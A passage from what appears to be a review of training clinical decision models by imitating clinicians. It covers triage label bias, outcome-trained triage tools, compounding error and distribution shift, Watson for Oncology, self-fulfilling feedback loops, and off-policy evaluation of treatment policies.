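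A policy that always assigns the level nurses chose most often could enlarge a gap like this. Suppose that for one kind of chest pain, nurses under-triage 55% of Black patients and 45% of White patients. A clone that follows this policy and can tell the groups apart, from recorded race or from a proxy such as address, would under-triage all of the Black patients and none of the White ones. If the errors were instead spread over many kinds of complaint and rare in each, the same policy could remove the gap. A developer can't tell from an average disparity which of these will happen, and has to check the clone's errors for each group against a standard other than the levels nurses assigned.

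The evidence on age seems contradictory at first. Sax and colleagues found that patients aged 80 and over had a one-third lower relative risk of under-triage than those aged 18 to 29. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, used 418,025 visits to one American academic hospital and found that the index works less well for older patients. On the ranking scale where 50 is chance, it scored 82 for predicting death or early intensive care at ages 18 to 64, and 75 at 80 and over. The older patients had about twice the risk of those outcomes as younger patients at the same triage levels.

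Much of the conflict arises because the relative risks in the 2023 study compare under-triaged visits only with correctly triaged ones. They leave out over-triaged visits, which made up 41% of visits by the youngest adults and 17% of visits by the oldest. As a share of all visits, under-triage was nearly the same in the youngest group (3.3%) and the oldest (3.0%). The two studies also define error differently. Under the California rule, an 80-year-old at level 3 who has blood tests and a scan counts as correctly triaged, even if patients like her die more often than younger people at level 3. A model that reproduced the levels exactly would carry over that difference in risk.

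Findings on language are also mixed. The 2023 study found slightly less under-triage among adults whose first language was not English. In *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (2026), which covers 74,564 behavioral health visits, nurses under-triaged 10.4% of children whose families preferred Spanish and 8.3% of those whose families preferred English. Under-triage differed little by race. Nurses over-triaged more than half of all visits. *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* (2025) found that staff at one hospital, who can call for an urgent assessment separately from the triage level, did so less often for patients who preferred a language other than English and for Black and Hispanic patients.

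The definition of under-triage may again be part of the reason. Some rules judge triage by the treatment patients later received. If doctors order fewer tests and drugs for people they have trouble talking to, such a rule will count fewer of those people as under-triaged, and will leave out some whose illness everyone missed.

### Models trained on a level

Halwani, Merdad and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting triage of pediatric patients in the emergency department*, trained six kinds of model on 7,125 children's records from a hospital in Jeddah. The models learned to reproduce the recorded triage level on the five-level Canadian scale. The best model matched the recorded level 98.4% of the time. Since the target was the recorded level, this figure does not measure how many of those levels were wrong.

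The result is also suspiciously high. The listed inputs are sex, age and six vital signs, but not the complaint that brought the child to hospital. No child in the data has a temperature of 37°C or a heart rate above 109, which is hard to believe for two years of pediatric emergencies. The researchers corrected implausible values and looked for outliers before training, which may have removed the readings of the sickest children. A Korean model by Choi and colleagues had a more typical result, with a precision and recall of about 73% for levels on the Korean scale.

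That Korean figure appears in *Interpretable Deep Learning System for Identifying Critical Patients* (2024), by Lin, Deng and colleagues, who also cite studies in which nurses in Taiwan, Brazil and Switzerland sorted written cases correctly only 56% to 60% of the time. To avoid copying nurses' errors, they collected records from 901 consenting patients at National Taiwan University Hospital between 2020 and 2022 and used the triage level a physician chose right after seeing each patient. They first trained part of the model on 268,716 older visits, but only to fill in masked measurements, so it did not learn from the nurses' triage levels in those records.

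The model matched the physician's triage level in 63% of cases, compared with 47% for the best rival method. Each test used only about 90 patients, although the researchers averaged the results over ten random splits. Overall accuracy also counts sending a stroke patient to the waiting room and seeing a sprain patient too early as equal errors. The nurse still has some influence on the model, because its inputs include the nurse's written description of the patient. If the nurse missed the seriousness of a case, that mistake may reach the model through the description.

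Lin and colleagues then ran the system on almost 6,500 patients in the autumn of 2022. Physicians could not label that many cases, so nobody knows how accurate the system's triage levels were. The system spread patients fairly evenly across the levels, while the existing one put most of them at level 3. The more even spread would be an improvement only if the right patients were moved out of level 3. Lin and colleagues could check the system's admission predictions, and it wrongly predicted discharge for 122 of the 316 patients whom doctors admitted.

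Better labels are scarce because they take a clinician's time, and they may exist for only some patients. In *Machine learning models predicting undertriage in telephone triage* (2022), Inokuchi, Iwagami and colleagues used records from a Japanese service that sends doctors to people's homes. Nurses sort callers by telephone, and the service sends a doctor to those in the two categories below "call an ambulance". A call counts as under-triaged if the doctor finds that the patient needs an ambulance, which happened with 298 of 15,442 callers. The best model detected 72% of under-triaged calls in the test data, but only about one in 20 of its alarms was correct.

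The service sent no doctor to callers whom nurses had put in the two lowest categories, so none of these callers has a label. The worst error would be for a nurse to refer a caller with a heart attack to a clinic the next day, and the model was trained on no labelled examples of this. If anyone applied the model to callers in these categories, its low alarm rate for them would be an extrapolation.

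Experts can also assign triage levels from the chart, and most earlier studies of triage accuracy relied on chart review or written cases. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (2026) used a consensus of expert nurses as its main standard. The nurses based their judgments on what was known when the patient arrived. This avoids blaming a nurse for events nobody could have foreseen, and it reduces the effect of one expert's mistakes. However, it does not correct a mistaken belief that all the experts share, and a reviewer with only the chart cannot see that the patient looked grey. The researchers therefore also checked their system against patients' later course. The system recognized more of the seriously ill patients than the nurse who first triaged them, with a similar rate of false alarms, though few patients had the most severe outcomes.

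### Training on what happened to the patient

A model can instead be trained to predict an outcome rather than the triage level. *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models* (Raita, Goto and colleagues, 2019) took this approach with 135,470 adult visits from a national American survey covering 2007 to 2015. The main outcome was death in hospital or direct admission to intensive care. On the ranking scale, the best model, a neural network, scored 86, compared with 74 for a model that used only the nurse's triage level.

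Of the 823 test patients who died or went to intensive care, nurses had put 409 at level 1 or 2, while the neural network flagged 657. But the network flagged 10,298 of the 40,641 visits overall, whereas nurses had put 5,814 at the top two levels, so each additional critical patient it caught came with about 17 additional false alarms. It also missed 69 of the 409 critical patients whom the nurses had recognized, so replacing the nurses with the network would have prevented some misses but caused others. Treating every patient flagged by either the nurses or the network as urgent would have caught 726 of the 823, but it would have meant rushing a third of all patients.

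The comparison may make the models look better than they are. Their inputs included other illnesses taken from diagnosis codes, which hospitals often assign after a visit, so the models may have had information that the nurses lacked. The researchers also excluded 67,674 visits with missing information. Below level 2, the index sorts patients mostly by the number of resources they will need, so the nurses were not trying to predict intensive care.

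There is a deeper difficulty, which is that risk and urgency are different things. A triage policy should put first the patients who lose most by waiting:

benefit of going first = P(harm if the patient waits) − P(harm if staff see the patient at once)

An outcome model estimates the probability of harm under the care patients usually got. For example, a man with advanced cancer might have a 30% chance of dying in this hospital stay if he waits and 29% if he is seen at once. A woman with a severe allergic reaction might have a 12% chance if she waits and 2% if a doctor gives her adrenaline at once. Nurses send patients like her straight in, so their death rate in the records is 2%. A model trained on deaths therefore ranks the man far above her, though going first would lower her risk by 10 percentage points and his by only 1. A clone would avoid this error, as it would with asthma in the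 pneumonia records, because it copies the nurses' decisions.

The rule of Sax and colleagues counts treatments as well as outcomes, which helps in this case because the adrenaline itself can mark the woman as urgent, but it distorts the labels in other ways. Under that rule, a heart attack patient at level 2 who reaches the catheter laboratory within an hour counts as under-triaged, because the treatment was so urgent. If the same patient takes longer than an hour, the level counts as correct, so a faster hospital appears to triage worse. When Sax and colleagues checked charts for their 2025 study, they agreed with fewer than half of the over-triage labels. Many of the labels belonged to patients whom nurses had rightly put at level 1, but who left for treatment elsewhere before any critical intervention took place in the emergency department. The researchers excluded those visits, but a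 model trained on the raw labels would learn that such patients could have waited.

The triage level can also partly determine the outcome. In the 2023 study, the critical drug that most often led to level 3 patients being classed as under-triaged was concentrated glucose, which treats dangerously low blood sugar. About half of the patients who received it were taking insulin or a related drug. Sax and colleagues suggest that, at a higher triage level, these patients might have had their blood sugar checked or been given food sooner. If some of them were well on arrival and their blood sugar fell while they waited, they were classed as under-triaged because of an effect of the wait.

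Admission is an even weaker target because a doctor decides it. Emergency physicians can differ twofold in how readily they admit patients, according to research that Sax and colleagues cite. Wong-Castillo, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Disparities in Emergency Department Admission and Wait Times*, note that earlier studies found different admission rates by patients' preferred language. A model trained on admissions learns the doctor's habits instead of the nurse's. Intensive care admission has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since it depends on free beds and on what patients want. Death is not a clinician's decision in that way, but it is rare, and many deaths would have happened however soon the patient was seen. Even so, Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, name short-term death and intensive care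 admission as the common reference standards for triage.

Predicting admission helps hospitals find beds early, which is a different purpose from judging urgency. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes a two-month study at seven New York hospitals that compared the predictions of over 500 nurses with those of a model trained on more than a million visits. Across nearly 50,000 visits, adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not significantly improve accuracy. This result is relevant to bed planning, but it does not show that a nurse's judgment of urgency is dispensable, because a patient may need to be admitted without needing to see a doctor immediately.

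### Outcome-trained triage in use

The main evidence from working departments is a study by Taylor and colleagues in *NEJM AI* of a tool that shows nurses a risk-based recommendation while they choose a triage level. According to Xi's summary in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (2026), nurses identified patients who needed critical care more accurately with the tool, and patients moved through the department faster. The medical website iatroX reports that, across 174,648 visits at three sites, the share of critical care patients whom nurses identified rose from 78.8% to 83.1%, and the median time from arrival to the first care area fell from 12 minutes to 8.

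If those figures are right, nurses with the tool recognized about four more of every 100 critical patients. That gain is worthwhile, but much smaller than a hospital might expect from a retrospective comparison like Raita and colleagues'. It may have been smaller because nurses already recognized most such patients, and because the tool is designed to let nurses overrule it.

A comparison of visits before and after a tool is introduced also reflects other changes, such as those in staffing, patient numbers and the attention that comes with a new project. The tool may also influence the outcome used to judge it. If a high-priority level makes doctors readier to send a patient to intensive care, the tool will appear to have identified a critical patient when its own rating contributed to the admission. Time savings also don't show that fewer patients died. A 2025 review by Sax and colleagues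 called for more research on how such tools affect patients once hospitals use them. Several of the study's authors also have a commercial tie. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic evaluation, lists Levin, Steinhart and Hinson at Danaher Diagnostics. This is a reason for an independent team to replicate the study, preferably with departments randomized to get the tool earlier or later.

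This evidence does not apply to a model trained to imitate the triage levels nurses assign. A tool trained on outcomes can draw a nurse's attention to a patient whom nurses usually miss. A model that imitates nurses would mostly confirm the nurse's first impression, and where nurses tend to make the same mistake, it would make the wrong level look better supported than it is. It might still help a newly trained nurse, or one at the end of a night shift, avoid occasional slips.

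Once such a tool is in use, the recorded triage levels partly reflect its recommendations. A model later trained on those levels will imitate the old tool as well as the nurses, and high agreement between nurses and the tool may only mean that nurses follow it. A hospital that wants to monitor or retrain the system needs some levels that nurses set before seeing the recommendation.

### A chatbot that nobody is known to have trained on triage records

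ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, advises people how soon to seek care. A study in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 tested it on 60 written cases and collected 960 responses. News reports gave different rates of under-triage, which are hard to interpret without the denominator. For example, if 200 of the responses had concerned emergencies and 100 of those had advised waiting, under-triage would be 50% of emergencies but about 10% of all responses. The test is relevant to people deciding at home whether to go to hospital, but it has little bearing on cloning. The service is not known to have been trained to imitate triage records, and a written case already contains facts that a nurse at the front desk would have to notice or ask about.

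## How a cloned policy behaves outside the pathway it learned from

A nurse usually assigns a triage level once per visit, but a treatment policy advises on the same patient many times, and each treatment changes the patient's state before the next decision. The policy's training records contain only the states that clinicians' own decisions led to, in one place and over one period. Distribution shift is a difference between the patients, practice or data a policy learned from and those present when it is used. It can come from the policy's own mistakes, a move to another hospital, the passage of time, or changes the policy causes in what clinicians do.

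### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Suppose a cloned policy treats the woman with sepsis from the first section, and nobody checks it. At eight in the morning it wrongly withholds a vasopressor, and by noon her mean pressure has dropped to 45. Clinicians seldom leave such a low pressure untreated for four hours, so the training records contain few patients like her. Many of those few were on comfort care, so the policy may have learned from them to keep withholding the drug, adding to its first mistake in what researchers call compounding error.

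Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad it can get. Let T be the number of decisions, and let ε be the share of decisions on which the policy departs from the expert in the states that the expert's own decisions lead to. Each decision has a cost between 0 and 1. If J is the expected total cost, π the policy and π* the expert, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

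A 72-hour stay divided into four-hour windows has 18 decisions. If a clone agrees with clinicians on 98% of decisions in held-out records, ε is 0.02. If mistakes had no effect on later decisions, the average patient would get the wrong treatment in 18 × 0.02 = 0.36 windows. The bound allows an average of up to 18² × 0.02 = 6.48 windows, out of a maximum of 18.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the growth by assuming that the policy gets every step wrong from its first mistake onward. It then adds up the steps remaining from each possible first mistake, weighted by the probability that the first mistake happens there. With a 2% chance of a mistake at every step, about 30% of patients suffer at least one, and the average loss per patient is 3.06 windows. The average can reach 6.48 only if the mistakes come early. For example, a 2% average over 18 decisions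 could mean a 36% chance of a mistake at the first decision and none afterwards, so that 36% of patients lose all 18 windows. Held-out records would show 98% agreement in either case, because the states in them come from clinicians' decisions.

A clinician who notices the problem can break the chain. The table gives the average number of wrongly treated windows under different assumptions, all with the same 98% agreement:

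| What follows a mistake | Windows of wrong treatment, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| A clinician always puts it right before the next window | 0.36 |
| A clinician puts it right before each new window 80% of the time | 0.44 |
| A clinician puts it right before each new window 20% of the time | 1.33 |
| Nobody puts it right, and mistakes are equally likely at every step | 3.06 |
| Nobody puts it right, and all first mistakes come at the first decision | 6.48 |

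Even fairly unreliable correction therefore removes much of the compounding, as long as the patient's condition is reversible. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) makes that condition precise. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If ε is now the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, the extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 2 and the same 2% error rate, this bound is 0.72. If a single mistake can ruin the whole stay, u can be as large as 18, and the bound returns to 6.48.

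Half a litre too much fluid does little harm to a patient with a healthy heart and kidneys, because the next doctor can give less. In a patient with a failing heart, the same excess might lead to days on a ventilator, whatever the next doctor does. To correct an error, the clinician must also notice it, which is harder if the tool's earlier advice has already shaped the day's plan.

Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, a method that trains a policy on the states its own mistakes lead to. Developers run the policy, ask the expert what to do in each state it reaches, add the answers to the training data, and retrain. After several rounds, the policy did better than earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. In a hospital, running the policy would mean letting it treat patients while it was still making mistakes. Developers could safely ask clinicians about states that arose under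 ordinary care, but the records already cover most of those. A simulator could supply the missing states if it modelled patients well enough.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that, for policies trained with the log-likelihood objective described in the first section, twice as many expert sequences can be enough to reach the same accuracy when a stay has 36 decisions instead of 18. The older analysis implies that four times as many would be needed, because the number grows with the square of the number of decisions. The proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, that the policy uses one rule throughout, and that the model can represent the expert's rule exactly. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall, adjusted for the length of the task, did not grow as the task got longer.

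Hospital records fit those assumptions badly. Clinicians treat similar patients differently, and Foster and colleagues show that when experts vary, the growth can again be quadratic unless mistakes are recoverable. Clinicians also use information that isn't recorded, so there may be no rule based on the recorded state alone that reproduces their decisions over a whole stay.

Imitation is riskier when the model sets an exact dose than when it picks a dose band. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that settles by itself after a disturbance. The instability comes from feedback between the system and the imperfect policy. If each four-hour window enlarged a dose error by 20%, the error would be 22 times as large after 17 windows. This is a result in control theory, and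 a limit on the dose would stop such growth in a patient. The paper also finds that expert data covering a good variety of states avoids the problem. Hospital records may provide some of that variety, since they include patients whom one doctor treated badly and another rescued.

### Another hospital

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, sort the causes of distribution shift into changes in technology, population and setting, and behavior. A move to another hospital can involve all three. They cite a Chinese system for diagnosing cataracts that was over 98% accurate in a pilot study but under 89% in a trial at several hospitals. They also cite a model for predicting the course of rheumatoid arthritis that scored 91 on the ranking scale at a university hospital but 74 at a public hospital serving poorer patients.

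Those systems diagnose or predict, and a condition such as a cataract is the same in any hospital. A cloned policy has an additional difficulty because it imitates what clinicians usually do, which depends on where they work. Suppose hospital A allows vasopressors only in intensive care, so 30 of 100 patients in a given state get one and the other 70 get more fluid. Hospital B lets emergency staff start the drug through a vein in the arm, and 75 of 100 similar patients get it. A clone from hospital A that recommends the most common action would recommend fluid for all 100 of hospital B's patients and agree with its clinicians in 25 cases. The clone has copied hospital A correctly, but hospital A's clinicians were following an intensive care rule that does not apply in hospital B.

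Low agreement in a new hospital is hard to interpret for the same reason. The clone may be processing the new hospital's data incorrectly, clinicians at its original hospital may have had worse habits, or clinicians at the new hospital may overuse the drug. Retraining on local records would raise agreement in all three cases, whichever treatment is better for patients.

Moving a policy between departments of the same hospital can cause similar trouble. A sepsis policy trained in intensive care has learned mostly from patients who had already received fluid elsewhere. In the emergency department, a patient with the same blood pressure may have had none. If the state includes the fluid given so far, the emergency patient falls outside the support of the training data. If it doesn't, the policy makes the same recommendation for both patients, and may recommend a vasopressor for someone who first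 needs a litre of fluid. The training records also omit the many emergency patients who recover without going to intensive care.

Test orders can also mean different things in different hospitals. A lactate order that reflects a doctor's worry in one hospital may be part of a standard set for every feverish patient in another. Finlayson and colleagues similarly warn that a routine set of orders can inflate risk scores.

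Little direct evidence shows how a cloned treatment policy behaves when it is moved to another hospital. A student project at Stanford University trained cloned and reinforcement learning policies to choose potassium doses, using separate samples of 200 patients from Boston and Stanford. The Boston clone chose an average of 4.9 milliequivalents per four-hour window, compared with 3.5 for the clinicians, while the Stanford clone's doses were closer to those of local clinicians. The training gave extra weight to rare doses, which may explain some of the excess. The student tested each policy only on patients from the hospital it had learned from, so the results do not show how either policy would perform at another hospital.

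### Watson for Oncology

The best-known treatment-advice system developed in one country and used in others was Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. For each patient, it classed treatments as recommended, worth considering or advised against. Specialists at the center trained it, so its advice reflected their preferences as well as guidelines and published research.

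Hospitals abroad mostly judged the system by concordance, the share of patients for whom its advice matched the local doctors' choice. At a cancer center in Bengaluru, India, concordance among 638 patients with breast cancer was 73% against the doctors' original decisions. It rose to 93% after the doctors reconsidered the cases on which they and the system had disagreed. Concordance was about 49% in a South Korean study of colon cancer, while a Chinese study found 96% for ovarian cancer and 12% for stomach cancer. The studies did not all count agreement in the same way, but that alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

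Local practice probably explains part of the gap. Doctors in East Asia often treat stomach cancer with S-1, a drug that American regulators have not approved, so a New York specialist would have had little reason to recommend it. Neither the 12% figure nor the 93% figure shows whether the system's advice was good medicine, because neither measures how patients would have fared.

In 2018, the medical news outlet STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. In one case, the system suggested a regimen including bevacizumab, which carries a warning about serious hemorrhage, for a hypothetical man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The report identified no real patient harmed by the system. STAT also reported that much of the training had used a small number of invented cases written by the New York specialists.

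Like a cloned policy, Watson for Oncology was built to reproduce what certain experts would do, without directly using whether those choices had helped patients. But a clone learns from decisions about real patients, whereas IBM combined specialists' answers to written cases with other sources. Written cases largely avoid hidden context, because the expert knows only what is on the page. However, a small set of cases can easily omit a combination such as lung cancer with bleeding, leaving no expert answers to imitate for those patients. Watson is therefore better evidence about applying one center's preferences elsewhere than about learning from hospital records.

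### A later year

Even a policy that stays in one hospital can meet unfamiliar conditions when that hospital changes. Finlayson and colleagues describe a well-documented case in which a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs suddenly got worse when the hospital changed its record software from CareVue to MetaVision. The new software stored identical measurements slightly differently, and the model had relied on the old format. After the researchers changed how they prepared the inputs, the model worked across both systems. A cloned policy reads the same kinds of input, so a software change could make it recommend the wrong treatment overnight, even if the patients and doctors stayed the same.

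New tests can have the same effect. Older troponin tests were positive almost only in heart attacks, but newer, more sensitive ones are also positive in many other conditions. A clone trained on the older results might recommend heart attack treatment for patients who have something else.

New billing codes can change which patients appear in the training data under a given diagnosis. According to research that Finlayson and colleagues cite, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost at once after American authorities introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, while recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell. Suppose 300 of 1,000 coded patients used to get a vasopressor, and the new codes add 1,000 milder cases, of whom 50 get one. The share falls from 30% to 17.5%, although no doctor has changed how they treat patients. A state that captures severity well would protect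 a cloned policy from this shift, but one that includes little more than the diagnosis and blood pressure would not. When the international disease codes moved from the ninth to the tenth edition, the recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories also shifted abruptly, by more than 20%, in claims from more than 18 million adults.

A new treatment changes the risk that an outcome predictor should assign to a given state. Finlayson and colleagues mention heart disease models that became inaccurate as more people took statins. A new treatment also changes which action a cloned policy should choose. Suppose a hospital adopts a guideline favoring earlier vasopressors, and the share of patients in some state who get one immediately jumps from 10% to 70%. Six months later, a developer retrains the clone on three years of old records plus the six new months, with equal numbers of patients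 each month. The clone learns to give a vasopressor immediately with a probability of 19%. Immediate treatment would become the most common action for that state in the training data only after six years under the new guideline.

Giving recent records more weight shortens the lag. At one American teaching hospital, researchers trained models on doctors' past orders to predict which orders doctors would place in 2013. A model trained on one month of data from 2012 scored 91 on the ranking scale and identified 52% of the orders doctors then placed, compared with 88 and 43% for a model trained on all of 2009. Using all the data from 2009 to 2012 was no better than using only the latest, unless the researchers halved a record's weight about every four months. At that rate, a one-year-old record counts for an eighth as much as a new one, and the clone in the example above would catch up with the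 new guideline in a little over six months.

The decay was uneven. Orders for pneumonia changed a great deal between 2009 and 2012, while those for planned procedures were stable. A single half-life would therefore discard useful examples for some conditions and keep outdated ones for others. Discounting older records also narrows the range of cases the policy can learn from, which matters most for rare conditions, where a hospital may need ten years of records to collect enough patients. The study measured how well the models predicted orders, so it cannot show whether the newer orders were better for patients.

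Developers can test for this decay by training on earlier years and testing on later ones. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes such a test of models that learned to reproduce clinicians' diagnoses and orders. The models did about equally well on new patients and on those they had seen in training. In a blinded comparison, clinicians judged the models' diagnoses much as they judged their colleagues'. But the test covers only changes that happened between those years, not the next change in software or guidelines. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* lists changing practice as a reason sepsis models may lose accuracy.

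### When advice becomes training data

Treatment records, like triage levels, start to reflect a tool's advice once clinicians follow it, and each round of retraining can strengthen the effect. In the example from the first section, clinicians gave fluids to 80 of 100 patients and a vasopressor to 20. Suppose a tool now recommends fluids for all 100, and clinicians who would have chosen a vasopressor follow the tool half the time. The new records show 90 patients given fluids and 10 given a vasopressor. A clone retrained on them learns to give the vasopressor a 10% probability, and the tool's agreement with clinicians has risen from 80% to 90%. If new clinicians come to see 10% as normal and also follow the tool half the time, the next clone learns 5%.

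If the original split in treatment came from the rota, this does little harm. If the 20 patients had weak hearts, more of them get the wrong treatment in each round, and the evidence that doctors treated them differently gradually disappears from the records. Finlayson and colleagues include such effects among changes in behavior. They cite studies in which radiologists who used computer-aided detection for mammograms became worse at finding cancers, partly because they relied on it too much.

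Withholding treatment is more dangerous, because the patient's death can make the decision look right. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) analyze this for models that predict outcomes in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their hypothetical example, a medical center wants to reduce overtreatment with radiotherapy at the end of life, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate. It then reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumors grow slowly. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center is now treating the wrong patients.

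A hypothetical example shows why a routine accuracy check would miss the harm. In it, half the patients have slow tumors and half have fast ones. With radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow tumors and 40% of those with fast tumors survive six months. Without it, 20% of those with fast tumors do. Before the change, when everyone was treated, the model scored 60 on the ranking scale. Afterwards, more patients with fast tumors die without radiotherapy, which widens the survival gap between the two groups and raises the score to 71.

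Comparing predicted with actual survival would reveal a change, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast tumors and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's predicted risks are right both before and after clinicians start using it, then it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A useful model's predicted risks should therefore become less accurate once clinicians use it. Their proofs cover a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and clinicians previously treated either everyone or no one. In their simulations, harmful models kept or improved their ranking scores even when treatment effects were of ordinary size.

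Retraining can strengthen the feedback loop. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example about ECMO, a form of heart and lung support. A model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital offers ECMO only above 10%. These patients no longer get it, and they die. A model retrained on the new records predicts 0%, and later improvements in ECMO that might have saved such patients never show up in the data.

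Plain cloning does not learn from deaths, so a death cannot strengthen its recommendation in this way, but treatment withheld on its advice can. In the invented comfort-care example, a clone recommended no vasopressor at very high lactate, although clinicians gave one to 29 of the 30 patients who wanted full treatment. If clinicians follow that advice for 10 of the 29, the next clone learns a 19% probability of giving a vasopressor instead of 29%.

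Outcomes then mislead the tool's reviewers. Suppose 8 of those 10 patients die, when about 5 would have died if given the drug. Before the tool was introduced, 68 of 71 untreated patients died (96%), most of them on comfort care. With the tool, 76 of 81 die (94%). A reviewer who saw only these totals might conclude that nearly all untreated patients are still beyond help and that the tool is right to withhold the drug.

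Balcarcel and colleagues point out that outcome predictors can also have the opposite problem. If a model warns of a fall in blood pressure and staff prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm, and the hospital may withdraw a model that works. A clone is less exposed to this because it is trained to predict the treatment, which is recorded whether or not the patient deteriorates.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. Developers could do the same for clinicians' actions if the hospital has stored what the tool recommended and whether the clinician saw it before deciding. This would leave a smaller dataset, and an unrepresentative one if developers keep only the cases in which doctors overruled the tool, since doctors probably overrule it most often for unusual patients. Both van Amsterdam and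 colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues favor trials that randomly assign the tool to some groups of caregivers or units and withhold it from others. Such a trial measures whether patients do better with the tool, and the groups without it provide decisions that its advice has not directly shaped, which developers can use to train the next version.

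## Testing a policy on past records

Before a hospital shows a policy's advice to anyone, developers can test the policy on records they kept out of training. They can count how often it agrees with clinicians or try to estimate how patients would have fared under it.

### Agreement when most hours bring no change

Suppose the test records cover 1,000 hours of intensive care. Clinicians made no change to treatment in 950 of those hours, raised a dose in 30 and lowered one in 20. A policy that never recommends a change matches the clinicians in 950 hours, so its accuracy is 95%. A second policy matches them in 900 of the 950 hours without a change, 24 of the 30 increases and 14 of the 20 decreases, so its accuracy is 93.8%. A developer who chose between them by accuracy would pick the one that never recommends a change.

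Balanced accuracy is the share of clinicians' decisions that the policy matches, calculated separately for each action and then averaged. The policy that never recommends a change scores 33% (100% for no change, 0% for increases and 0% for decreases), and the active one scores 82% (95%, 80% and 70%). But balanced accuracy gives little weight to false alarms. If the active policy recommends no change whenever it misses an increase or a decrease, it proposes a change in 88 hours, and clinicians made that change in only 38 of them. The score is also imprecise when some decisions are rare. Matching 14 of 20 decreases is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 88%. The counts for each rare action, along with the number of false alarms, are more informative than either score.

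A policy is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often clinicians took each action. For example, among all the states where it assigns a 30% probability to giving a vasopressor, clinicians should have given one in about 30%. A policy can be well calibrated without being useful. One that assigned the overall proportions (95%, 3% and 2%) to every hour would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish one hour from another.

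A model's average error can also look small just because there are many possible actions. Matsson and colleagues, whose method of keeping only the most common actions appeared in the first section, measured the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies over all possible actions. It was 1.3 percentage points for arthritis and 0.5 for sepsis. The two errors are about the same size relative to the average probability of an action, which is 12.5% for the eight arthritis treatments and 4% for the 25 sepsis dose combinations.

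### Estimating outcomes by reweighting patients

To judge whether a policy would help patients, researchers estimate its value, which Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, define as the expected total reward when the policy chooses the treatments. With importance weighting, a common form of off-policy evaluation, researchers look for patients whom clinicians happened to treat as the policy would have. They then count those patients more heavily, to stand in for the ones who got something else. If π is the policy under test, π₀ the clinician policy and T the number of decisions, a patient's weight is

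w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / π₀(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) / π₀(a_T | s_T)]

Of the 100 patients in the first section, 80 received fluids and 20 a vasopressor. To test a policy that always gives fluids, we give each of the 80 a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and the other 20 a weight of zero, so the 80 count as 100. The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of their outcomes. Many studies divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients (weighted importance sampling). This introduces some bias, but it makes the estimate vary less and keeps it within the range of the patients' actual outcomes.

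The more decisions a patient's care involves, the fewer patients have treatment that matches the policy throughout, and the more weight each of them gets. Suppose there are ten decisions, and clinicians chose the policy's action 80% of the time at each one. About 11% of patients (0.8¹⁰) would match throughout, each with a weight of about 9.3. If clinicians chose the policy's action half the time, about one patient in 1,000 would match throughout, with a weight of 1,024, and there would be a 61% chance that a test set of 500 patients contained no such patient.

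Effective sample size expresses how many patients an estimate really rests on:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

When some patients share one weight and the rest have zero, this is the number of patients with a nonzero weight, so 1,000 patients count as about 107 in the 80% case and about one in the 50% case. Unequal weights reduce it further. If one patient has a weight of 91 and nine others each have a weight of 1, the ten count as 1.2 patients.

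This problem also occurs in large datasets. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) describes a test of a reinforcement learning policy on 13,943 sepsis patients with ten decisions each. The researchers dropped one of their estimators from the comparison because the weights had almost no overlap and its results were meaningless.

The clinicians' probabilities are estimates, usually from a cloned policy, and their errors multiply across a patient's successive decisions. If the clone estimates a 70% probability for an action whose true probability is 80%, a patient who received that action ten times gets a weight 3.8 times too large. A calibration error that looks harmless on average can therefore change which patients most affect the result.

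### Testing the most common treatment

Matsson and colleagues designed their method around this limit. If a policy recommends only what clinicians often do, the estimate of its performance should rest on a reasonable number of patients who were treated as it recommends.

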